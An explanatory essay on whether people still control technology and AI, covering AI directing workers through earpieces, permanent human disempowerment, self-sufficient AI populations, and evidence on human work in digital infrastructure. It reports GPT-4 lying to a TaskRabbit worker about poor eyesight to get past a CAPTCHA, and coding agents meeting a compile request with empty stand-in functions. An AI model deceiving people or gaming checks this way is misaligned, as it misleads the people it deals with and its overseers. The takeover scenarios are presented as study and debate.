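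They also object that if Haff were right, efforts such as the United Nations' sustainable development goals would be futile. That would be unfortunate, but it isn't evidence that he is wrong. In his 2023 reply, Haff responds only to this part of the objection, arguing that attention to physical necessity is what reveals which humanitarian goals are achievable. He does not discuss the CFC ban or the German reactors. His own proposals also seem to require some collective control, since he suggests that people might accept rising energy use in exchange for steering the energy towards medicine or removing carbon from the air.

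The counterexamples, including Germany's closure of its last reactors in 2023, refute the claim that large technologies are beyond anyone's control, but not Haff's view of the technosphere as a whole. In both cases people had another way to keep their food cold or their lights on, and the total system kept growing. A deliberate, lasting cut in the world's energy use would be a much harder test.

Part of the disagreement is about words. Haff counts governments and political parties as components of the technosphere, so when a parliament bans a chemical, in his terms one component has acted on another. Donges and colleagues count the same event as people controlling technology. Their description is more useful to someone who wants to know whether people can get a dangerous gas out of refrigerators. Renn has a related worry about treating the technosphere as an agent, and warns against "subject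 swapping", the old habit of crediting a larger power such as Fate or Nature with the will that people have given up.

### A society run through earpieces

Nobody gives the orders in Haff's technosphere, but in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss a case in which a single AI gives all of them. Cotra asks about an AI population that depends on a thousand unskilled people, who wear head-mounted cameras and earpieces through which the AI directs them. Lee replies that an AI model could run a whole society this way and make all the high-level decisions. He thinks this would be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people do, although he and Cotra disagree widely about when robots will be able to do that.

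Lee thinks such a society would need tens of millions of people. A mine in Chile needs someone there for the one per cent of the work its robots can't do, and similar jobs exist all over the world. So the AI would need a great many people for physical work while hardly ever needing their judgement.

A woman might get an instruction from an AI, through an earpiece, to turn a valve. She has the means to refuse, because she can leave the valve alone or take the earpiece off. But she doesn't know what the valve is for or what will happen if she leaves it, and by the time she has worked it out, the AI may have sent somebody else. If the same AI also runs the farms, she may have no other way to eat. She meets only one of the four conditions, and only for her small part of the work.

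Lee believes, or at least hopes, that people wouldn't put up with this. They would stop the system if they all took their earpieces off together, though none of them can stop it alone. Cotra and Lee agree that the number of people AI systems need is worth tracking. Cotra notes that once it falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors might be enough to keep the systems running. In that case, everyone else's objections would make no practical difference.

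### Whose control?

Someone might own the AI behind the earpieces and set its goals. If the AI obeyed her, she would be in the position of Ashby's C, with a whole society as her regulator. A human being would then control the system, but that would be no comfort to the people wearing the earpieces.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) uses an episode of the animated series *Love, Death & Robots* to ask "who controls those who control the AI". In the episode, a superintelligent yogurt solves America's problems in return for a lease on Ohio, and later for supreme executive power. Most viewers take the yogurt to represent AI, but Carvalho suggests it could equally represent the economic and political elite that emerges from an AI revolution with new forms of power. In a scenario he presents as a tail risk, capable AI and robots end the mutual dependence between owners and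 workers, and elites lose their reasons to support public education or democratic institutions.

Pieper (2024), in *Technology as a Strategy of the Human?*, takes up an old dispute about whether technology is mainly a strategy of humans towards nature or of some humans over others. *Does the technosphere exist?* (2025) also treats the technosphere as a matter of power and domination, but finds nobody at the top. Following Marx, it describes the capitalist as an embodiment of capitalism's logic and not its master. Butler's mill owner is constrained in this way because he has to buy the better loom, but he still chooses which workers to dismiss when it arrives, a power they don't have over him. A person can have much more control over a system than others do without being able to change everything about it.

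Donges and colleagues place institutions between individuals and technology. In this arrangement, people in general control a technology only if they can direct their institutions and those institutions can direct the technology. Carvalho fears that the first connection will break, leaving a few people in charge of machines that work exactly as intended. Haff thought that the second had already broken, in which case winning an election or buying a company would make little difference. A new voting law might help with Carvalho's problem but not with Haff's. The claim that humans are in control is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which humans, and whether the others can replace them.

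### Control that people can take back

A person can hand over decisions and still keep control. Aghion and Tirole describe *contingent delegation*, in which an agent may start a project without asking and the principal may stop it later at some loss to herself. For example, voters' representatives can remove a president by impeachment, and investors can remove a management team by taking over the company. The principal will intervene only when the mistake harms her more than intervening would.

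Suppose the town signs a ten-year contract with a company whose software runs the waterworks, and keeps the right to end it at any time. In the first year, taking back the waterworks would cost £200,000, because two staff engineers still know how to run it by hand and another supplier is ready to take over. By the eighth year, the engineers have retired, the other supplier has closed, and the cost is £5 million. Although the contract hasn't changed, a council that would once have ended it over a loss of £300,000 will now tolerate a loss of £4 million.

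That is a serious loss of control, and the town can still reverse it if it is willing to pay. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, reserve the term *permanent human disempowerment* for a much worse case, in which humanity permanently loses both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction and any realistic way to restore it. They note that people might still be alive and even prosperous. They argue that delegation alone does not amount to this, because people may keep effective decision rights, replacements for what they have delegated, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

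In its eighth year the town still has the decision right and the council, but it has let the replacements go. It could train new engineers, so the loss would be permanent only if nobody could teach them or the software's owner could prevent it. Haff believed that the technosphere's autonomy had already passed the point where control could be regained and that its effects "cannot now be undone". He did not show that regaining control is impossible, and it is hard to see how anyone could show this in advance. It is much easier to find out how difficult taking back control would be. For example, the council could run the waterworks by hand for one day each year to test whether it still can.

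## Which work in digital infrastructure still needs people

In late 2026 every layer of digital infrastructure still needs people, mostly to repair it and to make decisions that come up rarely. Machines carry the traffic, restart failed programs and write much of the code. The evidence is much better for some layers than for others. The most quoted number, the share of web traffic that comes from machines, is the least useful for judging whether people are still needed.

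### Web traffic

In June 2026 Cloudflare, which relays and protects traffic for millions of websites, announced that bots were generating more web traffic than people. Tyson (2026), in *‘Bots have now passed human traffic online,’ Cloudflare boss laments*, reports that bots accounted for 57.5% and people for 42.5%. Cloudflare Radar's *Bot Traffic Worldwide* defines bot traffic as all non-human traffic, which includes search engine indexers, AI agents and password thieves' scripts. The French technology group Thales had already found a bot majority in its *Bad Bot Report* (2026), which puts bots at 53% of web traffic in 2025.

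The two firms count different things. Cloudflare's figure covers requests for web pages and leaves out video, mobile apps, games and email, according to VPNCentral's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare’s Web Page Traffic Data*. When Cloudflare counts all web traffic, the bots' share falls to 35.2%, according to TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026). This is probably because a person's browser also fetches the pictures, fonts and scripts on a page, which many bots ignore. The two Cloudflare percentages are consistent if each page a person opens triggers about two and a half times as many requests as each page a bot opens.

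Thales counts the traffic its own analysts observe. Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic* divides Thales's 53% bot share into 40% "bad" bots, which attack or scrape sites, and 13% harmless ones. Osmonbekov reports that, by Thales's measure, bot traffic overtook human traffic in 2023, but no company can see the whole web to confirm this.

Both firms sell protection against bots, so high estimates of bot traffic are good for their business. Cloudflare's finance chief told investors that non-human traffic might reach 1,000 times human traffic within five years, though he added that his predictions had been wrong before. He said the web would then have to become much more efficient, and Cloudflare offers services to make it so. The firms' figures therefore call for caution, though few others have as much data. The estimates could also be too high or too low because of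 detection errors. Osmonbekov cites a University of Bamberg study in which detection systems misclassified 7 to 15% of real traffic, while agents that imitate human browsing often go undetected.

Even a perfect count of visits would measure activity, not need. TechSpot's *Cloudflare says humans could become a "rounding error"* (2026) repeats an example from Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, in which someone shopping for a camera might check five shops, while an AI agent might check 5,000 sites for her. If one shopper in a hundred used such an agent, it would make 5,000 visits and the other 99 shoppers would make 495, so machines would account for 91% of the visits. All hundred customers would still be human, and if they lost interest in cameras, the agent would have nothing to look for. Cloudflare's forecast assumes that human traffic won't fall.

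IBM's *The web's top user?* makes a similar point, quoting a staff member who called the new figures "a bit of a shift, but not a seismic one". One question to a research agent can set off about 20 searches, and programs have indexed and copied the web for decades. AI bots also made up a small share of traffic until recently, averaging only 4.2% of page requests in 2025, according to VPNCentral.

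Bots matter to the people who pay for websites. TechnologyChecker reports that in the four weeks to 22 June 2026, the AI company Anthropic read about 4,580 pages for every visitor it sent back to the sites, although the ratio fell to 988 over the third quarter. A site that depends on advertising gains very little from that exchange. People still decide which bots may access a site. Cloudflare's staff approve well-behaved bots by hand, and site owners set the rules for the rest.

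### Data centres and their hardware

Microsoft ran something close to a removal test on a data centre. In June 2018, it lowered a sealed steel vessel with 864 servers to the seabed off Orkney, Scotland, for Project Natick, and left it there until July 2020. Nobody could go inside to replace a part. The servers failed at one-eighth the rate of a control group on land.

The vessel's results do not establish that data centres do better without people, because the vessel was also filled with dry nitrogen, which corrodes metal less than the oxygen in ordinary air, and cooled by the sea. Microsoft's engineers suspected that the nitrogen and the absence of people knocking into components were the main causes of the results, but could not say how much each contributed. Testing an unstaffed hall on land with ordinary air would have helped to separate the two effects.

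The trade publication DatacenterDynamics reported in 2024 that six of 855 servers had failed under water, against eight of 135 in the control group on land. With so few failures, the true failure rate under water could easily be a quarter of the rate on land, or a twentieth. Even if nobody had replaced the eight servers that failed on land, about 94% of the control group would still have been working after two years. So a data centre may be able to go two years without repairs even in ordinary air, if its owner can spare a few servers.

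According to Microsoft, a "lights-out" data centre takes failed servers offline, and its owner replaces all the servers about once every five years. Until then, spare capacity makes up for the failed servers, so no technician has to repair them.

No one worked inside the vessel, but people outside it kept it running. A Microsoft team operated it remotely, using AI to monitor it for signs of failure. Green Marine, a local marine firm, helped install, maintain and retrieve it. Installation and retrieval each took a crew a full day in unusually calm seas. The vessel's electricity came by cable from the Orkney grid, which has its own engineers. A removal test that also removed these people would have had a different result.

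The project did not lead to a product. Noelle Walsh, who ran Microsoft's data centres, told DatacenterDynamics in 2024 that the company was not building any under the sea. She said the experiment had worked and Microsoft was applying the lessons elsewhere. The Chinese company Highlander has since put commercial data centres on the seabed.

AI hardware is a harder case because the chips run hot and thousands of them work on one calculation, so a single fault can stop them all. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes 54 days of training at Meta on up to 16,384 chips. The job stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about once every three hours, mostly because of confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Only three interruptions needed significant manual work. Software handled the rest, typically by restarting the job from its last saved state. This is strong evidence that machines can keep a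 data centre operating, but much weaker evidence that they can repair one, since restarting a job doesn't fix a broken chip.

### Writing software

OpenAI builds software agents, and its *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often agents finish, without human help, the tasks its researchers give them. For October, the estimate was 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%.

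Agents' success rate depends heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, they succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of jobs writing the code that runs finished models and delivers their answers to users. That code is part of digital infrastructure, and agents still needed help with three-quarters of these jobs.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's caveat that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so a higher success rate may not mean the agents have become more capable. The rate would rise without any improvement in the agents if researchers learned to delegate only suitable tasks, and it would understate any improvement if they began delegating harder ones.

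A success rate of 46% also leaves a lot for people to do when tasks depend on each other. If a project consists of three such tasks in a row, each with the same chance of success regardless of how the others went, the agents would complete all three without help about one time in ten. Otherwise, someone has to find out which task went wrong, which may take longer than fixing it.

OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. This measures only how useful the agents are, and measures it weakly because the question was hypothetical. A team that would give up 40% of its staff still wants to keep the other 60%. Udinmwen (2026) reports on the same figures in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* and quotes OpenAI's view that "humans are still central to AI development".

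The Bun rewrite shows in more detail what the remaining person does. Bun runs programs written in JavaScript, the main language of the web, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. It was 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and their mistakes caused crashes. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it to Rust, which catches many such mistakes before the program runs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. He did it in 11 days in May, using copies of Anthropic's Claude, for about $165,000 at list prices.

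At the busiest times, about 64 copies worked at once. One copy translated a file, two others looked for mistakes in it, and another fixed them. The translated code at first produced about 16,000 errors, which the copies divided among themselves. They then ran Bun's existing tests and worked through the failures. Two days after the first full automated run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

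Sumner's own work was planning and supervision. Before any translation started, he spent about three hours working out with Claude how patterns in one language should map to the other, then tried the process on three files before running it on 1,448. He watched the output and changed the process when it went wrong. Two minutes into the first full attempt, agents began to undo each other's work, so he had them instructed not to use the commands responsible. Later, when he asked for code that would compile, they met the request by replacing some difficult functions with empty stand-ins. He added a rule that reviewing agents should reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. At the end, he checked that the tests were really running and merged the new code.

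In its first form, the rewrite would probably have failed without Sumner, since the agents were deleting one another's work. But his corrections were general rules that somebody could write into the agents' instructions for the next project. The tests would be harder to do without. They check more than a million separate things about how Bun behaves, and because they were written in a third language, they worked on the new version without changes. With poor tests, Sumner would have had a million new lines of code and no good way to tell whether they were right.

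The tests missed 19 known faults that the rewrite introduced, all since fixed, but the new version also fixed 128 old ones. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a version of Claude that was not yet public, so he had a strong incentive to present the model favorably. There is also evidence beyond his account. Anthropic's programming tool has run on the new Bun since June, and Willison (2026), an independent programmer, found the unreleased Bun version number in his own copy of the tool.

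### Keeping services running

The engineers who keep online services working have a much less orderly job. When an alarm goes off, they have to find the cause and fix it while customers wait. By 2026 several companies sold AI agents for this work. One agent, Devin Oncall, responds to the alarm first and passes it to a human when necessary.

In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) tested such agents on live copies of realistic online services. They broke each service in one of 90 ways and gave the agent up to half an hour to diagnose the fault and restore the service. Agents diagnosed the fault correctly in 38 to 73% of cases and restored the service in 40 to 79%, depending on the agent and model. The best agent did both in 61%.

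An agent can restore a service without understanding what was wrong with it. When their diagnosis was mistaken, agents still fixed the problem between 22 and 62% of the time, by recognising a familiar symptom or trying one thing after another. Human engineers do this too, but it works badly on unfamiliar faults, and the agents did much worse on those. When Clark and colleagues made a disk return occasional errors, every agent they examined attributed the errors to the application, and none suggested checking the disk. In another set of problems, overloads continued after their original cause had gone because every failed request was sent again. No agent identified both of the conditions that together produced these overloads.

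*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) made the test more like a bad night at work by giving agents many faults rather than one. About sixty arrived over an hour, with roughly six active at any time. The agents received a stream of alarms and had to work out which belonged together. The best agent scored 41.3 out of 100, mostly for noticing and locating faults. The method that repaired the most faults in time was a set of fixed rules with no AI, and it repaired 2.4% of them.

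As faults accumulated, the agents wrote more reports but did little more to fix the faults. One agent went from about four reports per turn to more than 35. Some agents left customers worse off than if nobody had acted. In one run, an agent found the right service, then tried two changes that didn't help and one that the system refused. It reached the correct repair two minutes before the fault was due to end, which was too late to count.

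These results probably understate what AI can do. Tian and colleagues used two cheaper models, spent less than $8 on each run and gave the agents under two minutes per turn. Each fault lasted only four to twelve minutes, and the load was deliberately heavier than in ordinary operation. With five faults instead of sixty, one agent fully resolved about 17% of them, up from none. The ten methods also did not include a human engineer, who might struggle with sixty faults in an hour too. The benchmark therefore shows that these agents could not run the service alone, but not that people would have done better.

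Automation may also be creating more work for people. Clark and colleagues cite one estimate that AI-written code contains 1.7 times as many defects as human-written code. Tian and colleagues cite a study of a large cloud service in which faults in code and settings caused about 40% of serious incidents. If machines produce changes faster than anyone can check them, more of those faults may reach customers.

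### Outages that people had to fix

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs in the innermost part of Windows, where a crash takes down the whole computer. On 19 July 2024 it sent customers a small update that made the software look for a 21st piece of data where there were only 20. Because of a bug, the company's automatic checks had passed the update. The distribution system worked as intended, and Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed.

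CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then many of the computers were crashing every time they started, usually before they could download the correction. People had to go to each machine, start it in a special mode, delete one file and restart it. If the disk was encrypted, they first had to find a 48-digit key. At fifteen minutes per machine, the work would have taken about 2.1 million hours, though some machines needed much less because repeated restarts occasionally gave the correction time to download. It took about ten days to get 99% of the computers working again.

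The repair took little skill, but it required someone with physical access to the machine, because the fault had cut off the only route for a remote repair. Microsoft has since given Windows a way to download fixes in recovery mode, so a similar accident would need fewer people on site.

In October 2025, software at Amazon's cloud business failed and could not recover by itself, though engineers could still reach the machines. According to Amazon, the failure began with DynamoDB, a database on which many of its other services rely. One program drew up lists of the database's network addresses, and several copies of another program put them into use. On the night of 19 October, one copy ran late and installed an old list over a new one. A second copy, which was clearing away old lists, deleted the old list that had just been installed. This left the database in Amazon's Virginia region without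 an address, and the mismatch stopped every copy from installing another list.

Engineers restored the addresses by hand after about two and a half hours. But while the database was unreachable, the system that manages Amazon's rented servers had lost contact with many of them. It tried to reconnect to all of them at once, fell behind, and had to retry those that timed out. Amazon had no established procedure for this, so engineers reduced the incoming work and restarted selected machines until the system caught up. Full recovery took about fourteen hours from the first fault. Amazon switched off the address programs worldwide until it could correct them.

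The second half of that outage was a self-sustaining overload. Seven months later, none of the agents in SREGym fully diagnosed this type of failure. The engineers had to decide which customers' requests to hold back during the recovery, which was a choice about priorities as well as a technical one.

Cases like these cannot show how often people are needed, because outages become famous only when automatic repair fails, unlike the 416 interruptions that Meta's software handled by itself. But the cases do show that a service that repairs itself almost every time may still fail without people, perhaps once in several years and for everybody at once.

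In *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, the Associated Press reported large outages between 11 and 17 November 2026 at Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The government and the companies had no evidence that the failures were connected or that an attack had caused them, and Microsoft said AI did not cause its problems.

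AI has become good at finding security flaws, organisations are hurrying to fix them, and a hurried fix can break something else. The US director of national intelligence said this caused the National Security Agency's outage. Finding flaws faster therefore makes more work for the people who install the fixes, at least until machines can install them safely too.

### Hidden labour

People are easy to overlook in a system that works well, and some companies have reasons to keep them out of sight. In *The Automation Charade* (2018), the writer and film-maker Astra Taylor used the word "fauxtomation" for services that look automatic because customers never meet the people who do the work. In *Ghost Work* (2019), a study of people paid to do small online tasks, Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri argued that each advance in automation leaves some cases that machines can't handle. Companies hire people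 for those cases, and when machines learn to handle them, new ones appear.

Amazon's shops without checkouts are a much-debated example. Cameras and sensors record what customers take, and Amazon bills them afterwards. The Information reported in 2024 that about 1,000 people in India had been helping with this, and that in 2022 they reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 sales. Amazon disputed this, saying that the workers mainly labelled recordings to improve the system and checked only a small minority of visits.

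The disagreement matters because whether the shops needed these workers depends on what the workers did. If they had to check most sales, the shops would have failed within a day without them. If they were mainly preparing examples for the next version, the shops could have run for months without them but would have stopped improving. Finding hidden workers proves that a company exaggerated its automation, but not that the system needs them.

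*Cable repair.* Seabed cables carry nearly all data between continents. The world's roughly 600 cable systems have around 200 faults a year, mostly caused by fishing gear and anchors. Traffic can usually take another route, so a well-connected country might not notice the loss of its repair crews for months, but a remote island would notice at once. When a volcanic eruption broke Tonga's only international cable in January 2022, the repair took about five weeks. Nothing suggests that this work is disappearing. On land, AT&T's chief executive says AI has created a need for 200,000 fibre and telecommunications workers, though as an employer he has an interest in attracting applicants.

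Data labellers describe pictures or rate a model's answers so that the model can learn from their judgements. *Time* reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour for labelling violent and abusive text for OpenAI. A finished model runs without labellers, but companies need them to build its successor. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI dismissed about 500 general labellers and announced that it would hire many more specialists in fields such as medicine and finance. Simple labelling seems to be shrinking, while expert labelling has grown, though companies need it only as long as the experts know something the models don't.

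Content moderation, the work of deciding which posts break a platform's rules, has gone further in the same direction. In August 2025, when TikTok was planning to cut hundreds of moderation jobs in Britain, it said that automatic systems already made more than 85% of its removals of rule-breaking posts. That percentage has the same weakness as the traffic figures, because most removals are easy and the remainder may include the threats and disputed political posts that matter most. A platform would keep running at first without moderators, but how long it could keep its advertisers and stay within the law would depend on how badly the machines handled that remainder.

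An online shop can take an order automatically, but people or machines still have to move the goods through a warehouse. In 2025 Amazon said it had deployed its millionth robot, at a time when it employed about 1.5 million people. That October the *New York Times* described internal documents in which Amazon's robotics team hoped to avoid more than 600,000 American hires by 2033, while the company sold about twice as many products. Amazon responded that the documents gave an incomplete picture. The company could avoid these hires without dismissing anyone. If sales doubled and the number of warehouse workers stayed level, the number of workers per parcel would fall by about half.

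Gray and Suri's argument fits much of this, since work has kept reappearing at the edge of what machines can do. But this is only the pattern so far, and their argument includes no reason why it must continue. It can continue only if machines cannot quickly learn the new tasks. Labelling is an awkward example because its purpose is to train a machine to work without the labeller.

### When an AI agent hires a person

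Some new work exists because AI agents lack bodies. In a safety test that OpenAI described in 2023, its model GPT-4, with help from researchers, contacted a worker on the errands website TaskRabbit to get past a puzzle designed to keep bots out. The worker asked, partly as a joke, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle. A website's owner had deliberately created the need for a person by using the puzzle, and that need lasted only until models could solve such puzzles.

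Errands in the physical world are harder to take over. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents search for people and book them to collect a parcel, photograph a building or attend a meeting. In its first weeks, the site had far more people offering to work than errands for them to do. A reporter for *Wired* who signed up found that the jobs he was offered were mostly publicity for AI companies, so at least some of the early demand came from people who wanted attention for their agents.

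Even so, the service is a small working version of the earpiece society that Cotra and Lee imagined. Someone who carries a parcel across town for an agent may not know who, if anyone, asked the agent to send it.

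## Whether machines could keep going with no people at all

No AI system today could keep running without the people who maintain its power supply, and forecasts of when one might do so differ by decades. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, writing in Planned Obsolescence, defined a *self-sufficient AI population* as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power stations, factories and robots that support them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

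This question applies the removal test to everybody at once, with no time limit. Under the definition, Cotra's AI population only has to survive and multiply to succeed, whereas a payment network with nobody left to pay has lost its purpose even if its computers still run well.

### What self-sufficiency would take

The AIs would first have to stay switched on. Power lines fall, pumps wear out and roofs leak, so robots would have to do all the repairs that people do now, including repairs to the robots themselves. Making copies would be easier at the start, because the AIs could compress themselves into smaller models and fit more copies on the chips they already had. If they halved their size three times, eight copies would fit in the space of one. Once those savings ran out, more copies would require more chips and all the work needed to make and power them, from mining quartz to building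 power stations.

Cotra adds requirements that matter only over a longer period. The AIs would have to find substitutes for materials or energy sources that ran short, cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry, and protect themselves against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which can bring down power grids. She concludes that they would have to discover new science, eventually far beyond what people know. The word "indefinitely" therefore makes the definition very demanding. Machines that ran for two hundred years and then ran out of some mineral would not meet it, although by any ordinary standard they would have stopped needing people.

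The definition also depends on what machines are actually doing when the people disappear. Suppose an AI could run a power station through robots, but the station's owner employs human crews and has never bought the robots. If the crews died, the AI might not be able to build the robots before the power failed. Cotra considers this dependence an advantage of her definition, because she expects AI companies and chip makers to automate as soon as they can and doubts that regulation or habit would delay them by more than a couple of years. That is plausible for AI companies, which are already trying to automate their own research, but less so for mines and electricity grids, which have other customers and regulators.

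### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. When Cotra and Lee debated the question in 2026, Lee gave such a population less than a 10% chance of existing within twenty years. His median was fifty years, and he put the chance that it never happens at 10 to 20%.

In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Cotra said that AI will probably surpass the best human experts at everything a person can do from a computer in the early 2030s. She said people could then build robots for it, and within perhaps a year or two it could be running chip plants, repairing them and gathering their raw materials. She was very unsure how hard the physical part would be.

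Lee's doubts come from writing about robots. Six years before the debate, he went to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunch at four miles an hour, and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since, but its robots still aren't everywhere, and he cannot name any technical breakthrough that they lacked. He also recalled that Waymo's driverless cars handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and that nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. A car that meets 1,000 situations a day would make ten mistakes a day at 99% and one every ten days at 99.99%.

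Lee's two examples of slow technologies are a small sample, and both had to satisfy regulators and paying customers on public streets. Robots in a private chip plant would have an easier time. But the examples are a good reason not to assume that a working demonstration means the work is nearly done. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid prototype with all the necessary abilities to 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap and easy to repair.

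### Hands and touch

Cotra suspects that humanoid robots are not very useful yet because they have bad brains rather than bad bodies, in which case better AI could quickly make existing robots useful. Lee thinks the bodies are also far from good enough. He says a robot can learn to dance fairly easily, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force, and the human hand has a great many touch sensors to help it.

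The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, has made the most detailed case for this view. Fortune (2026) reports him saying that the hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch alone. AI learned to handle speech and images from large collections of recordings and pictures, but he says "we do not have such a tradition for touch data". If he is right, better AI models would not help much until somebody had collected touch data to train them on.

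Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, relayed one reply, that a robot doesn't have to copy the human hand. Driverless cars have cameras that are worse than human eyes but make up for it with radar and laser ranging, and a robot's hand might similarly combine pressure sensors with infrared. Robot hands are also improving. The robot maker 1X has covered one in a skin that detects pressure, and says it can pick up single screws, zip a jacket and plug in a charging cable, according to Dezeen's *1X Technologies designs humanoid hand to "match or surpass human capability"*. These examples are the maker's own and don't show how often the hand fails.

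Lee conceded that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks if somebody redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. Poor hands would then make self-sufficiency more expensive but not impossible, although people would presumably have to install most of the new knobs.

### Repair costs and the number of robots

Lee is more worried about repair. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. Cotra asked whether it would be right to extrapolate once everyone agreed that the bodies were good enough and output was doubling every year. Lee accepted that manufacturing costs fall predictably as production grows. But he said a robot will never pay for itself if its elbow motor wears out after a week and it has to go back to the factory.

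To see the effect of a short working life, suppose factories make 10,000 robots in the first year and double their output every year after that. After n years they would have made 10,000 × (2ⁿ − 1) robots. The table shows how many would be working at the end of each period.

| Years | If none wear out | If each lasts one year | If each lasts one week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.3 million | 640,000 | 12,000 |
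| 10 | 10 million | 5.1 million | 98,000 |
| 14 | 164 million | 82 million | 1.6 million |

If output doubles every year, using robots that last only one year delays the growth of the fleet by just one year, because half of all the robots ever made are less than a year old. Using robots that last only a week delays it by nearly seven years.

Short robot lifetimes become a much greater burden when growth stops. To keep ten million robots working, factories would have to make a million a year if each lasted ten years, ten million if each lasted one year, and 520 million if each lasted a week. No fleet, whatever its size, can maintain itself if each hour of a robot's work requires more than an hour of other robots' work in repairs and replacement.

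Actual production has already passed the table's starting point. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, counted more than 22,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 and expected over 50,000 for the whole year, about three times as many as in 2025. Its count for the first nine months was more than 38,000, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports a Chinese industry body's first-half figure that is nearly twice Counterpoint's, even though it covers only China. But if output doubles every year, an error of that size changes the date of any milestone by only about a year.

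If humanoid robot shipments start at 50,000 in 2026 and double every year, the total shipped would reach 10 million during 2033 and 100 million by the end of 2036, close to the date in Cotra's forecast. Professional forecasters agree with the early part of this path. In April, *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026), by the research firm IDC, forecast more than 510,000 shipments in 2030. By the autumn IDC had raised this to more than 750,000, according to Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026), close to the 800,000 that doubling would give. For 2035, however, the research firm Omdia expects 2.6 million, about a tenth of what doubling would give. Koetsier puts the current average price at just under $30,000. At that price, the 51 million robots that doubling would give in 2036 would cost about $1.5 trillion, so the robots would have to be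 very useful or much cheaper to sell in those numbers.

Few of today's humanoids do the sort of work that an AI population would depend on. Counterpoint found that over 60% went to entertainment, research and the production of training data, against 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics. In factories, the Chinese maker UBTech's robots are about half as efficient as people, according to VnExpress' *Humanoid robots only half as efficient as humans*, and people have to swap the robots' hands for different tasks. (A robot that works at half speed for sixteen hours does as much as a person does in eight, so the hands may be the bigger problem.)

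Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. A tripling in one year is such a sign, but it would be stronger evidence if the robots were working long shifts, since a robot that performs on a stage doesn't have to last. The shipment figures don't show how long the robots last. In Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), AgiBot, the largest maker, calls long-term maintenance an entirely separate challenge from building a prototype.

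### Tacit knowledge in chip plants

Some knowledge is *tacit*, meaning that people use it but nobody has written it down. Lee imagines that everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and the textbooks. He thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know details such as which settings prevent a particular fault in a particular machine.

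Cotra replies that companies may already have trained AI systems on this knowledge by then, because replacing the workers would be profitable. Alternatively, Cotra suggests, the AIs may learn so quickly in general that they could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee questioned whether replacing the workers in chip plants would be very profitable. He assumed that the plants have already automated most routine tasks and keep people mainly to fix machines. Replacing them would save their salaries but not necessarily produce more chips. Cotra answered that AI companies want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes them, can supply. Collier had pointed out that a shortage of trained staff is one obstacle to building plants in America. If tacit knowledge limits the number of plants, getting a machine to learn it would be worth a great deal.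 Lee's argument about difficulty therefore partly undermines his argument about incentives.

Lee also imagines the experts disappearing before anyone has learned from them, while in Cotra's forecast the AIs would have spent ten years alongside them. If some knowledge were still missing, the AIs would have to recover it before their existing chips failed. If the chips failed only as often as the servers in Microsoft's control group on land, 54% would survive twenty years, which might be long enough to relearn a good deal. The true figure would probably be lower, since AI chips run hotter and old hardware fails more often. The AIs would also need electricity throughout.

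### Tasks scattered across the world

Lee also thinks there are too many small jobs in too many places. Besides the mine in Chile, he mentions people who climb telephone poles to replace cables and crawl under floors to connect them. A hundred mines that each need a person one per cent of the time could share one person if they were next to each other. If they are spread around the world, they need a hundred people, each idle almost all the time.

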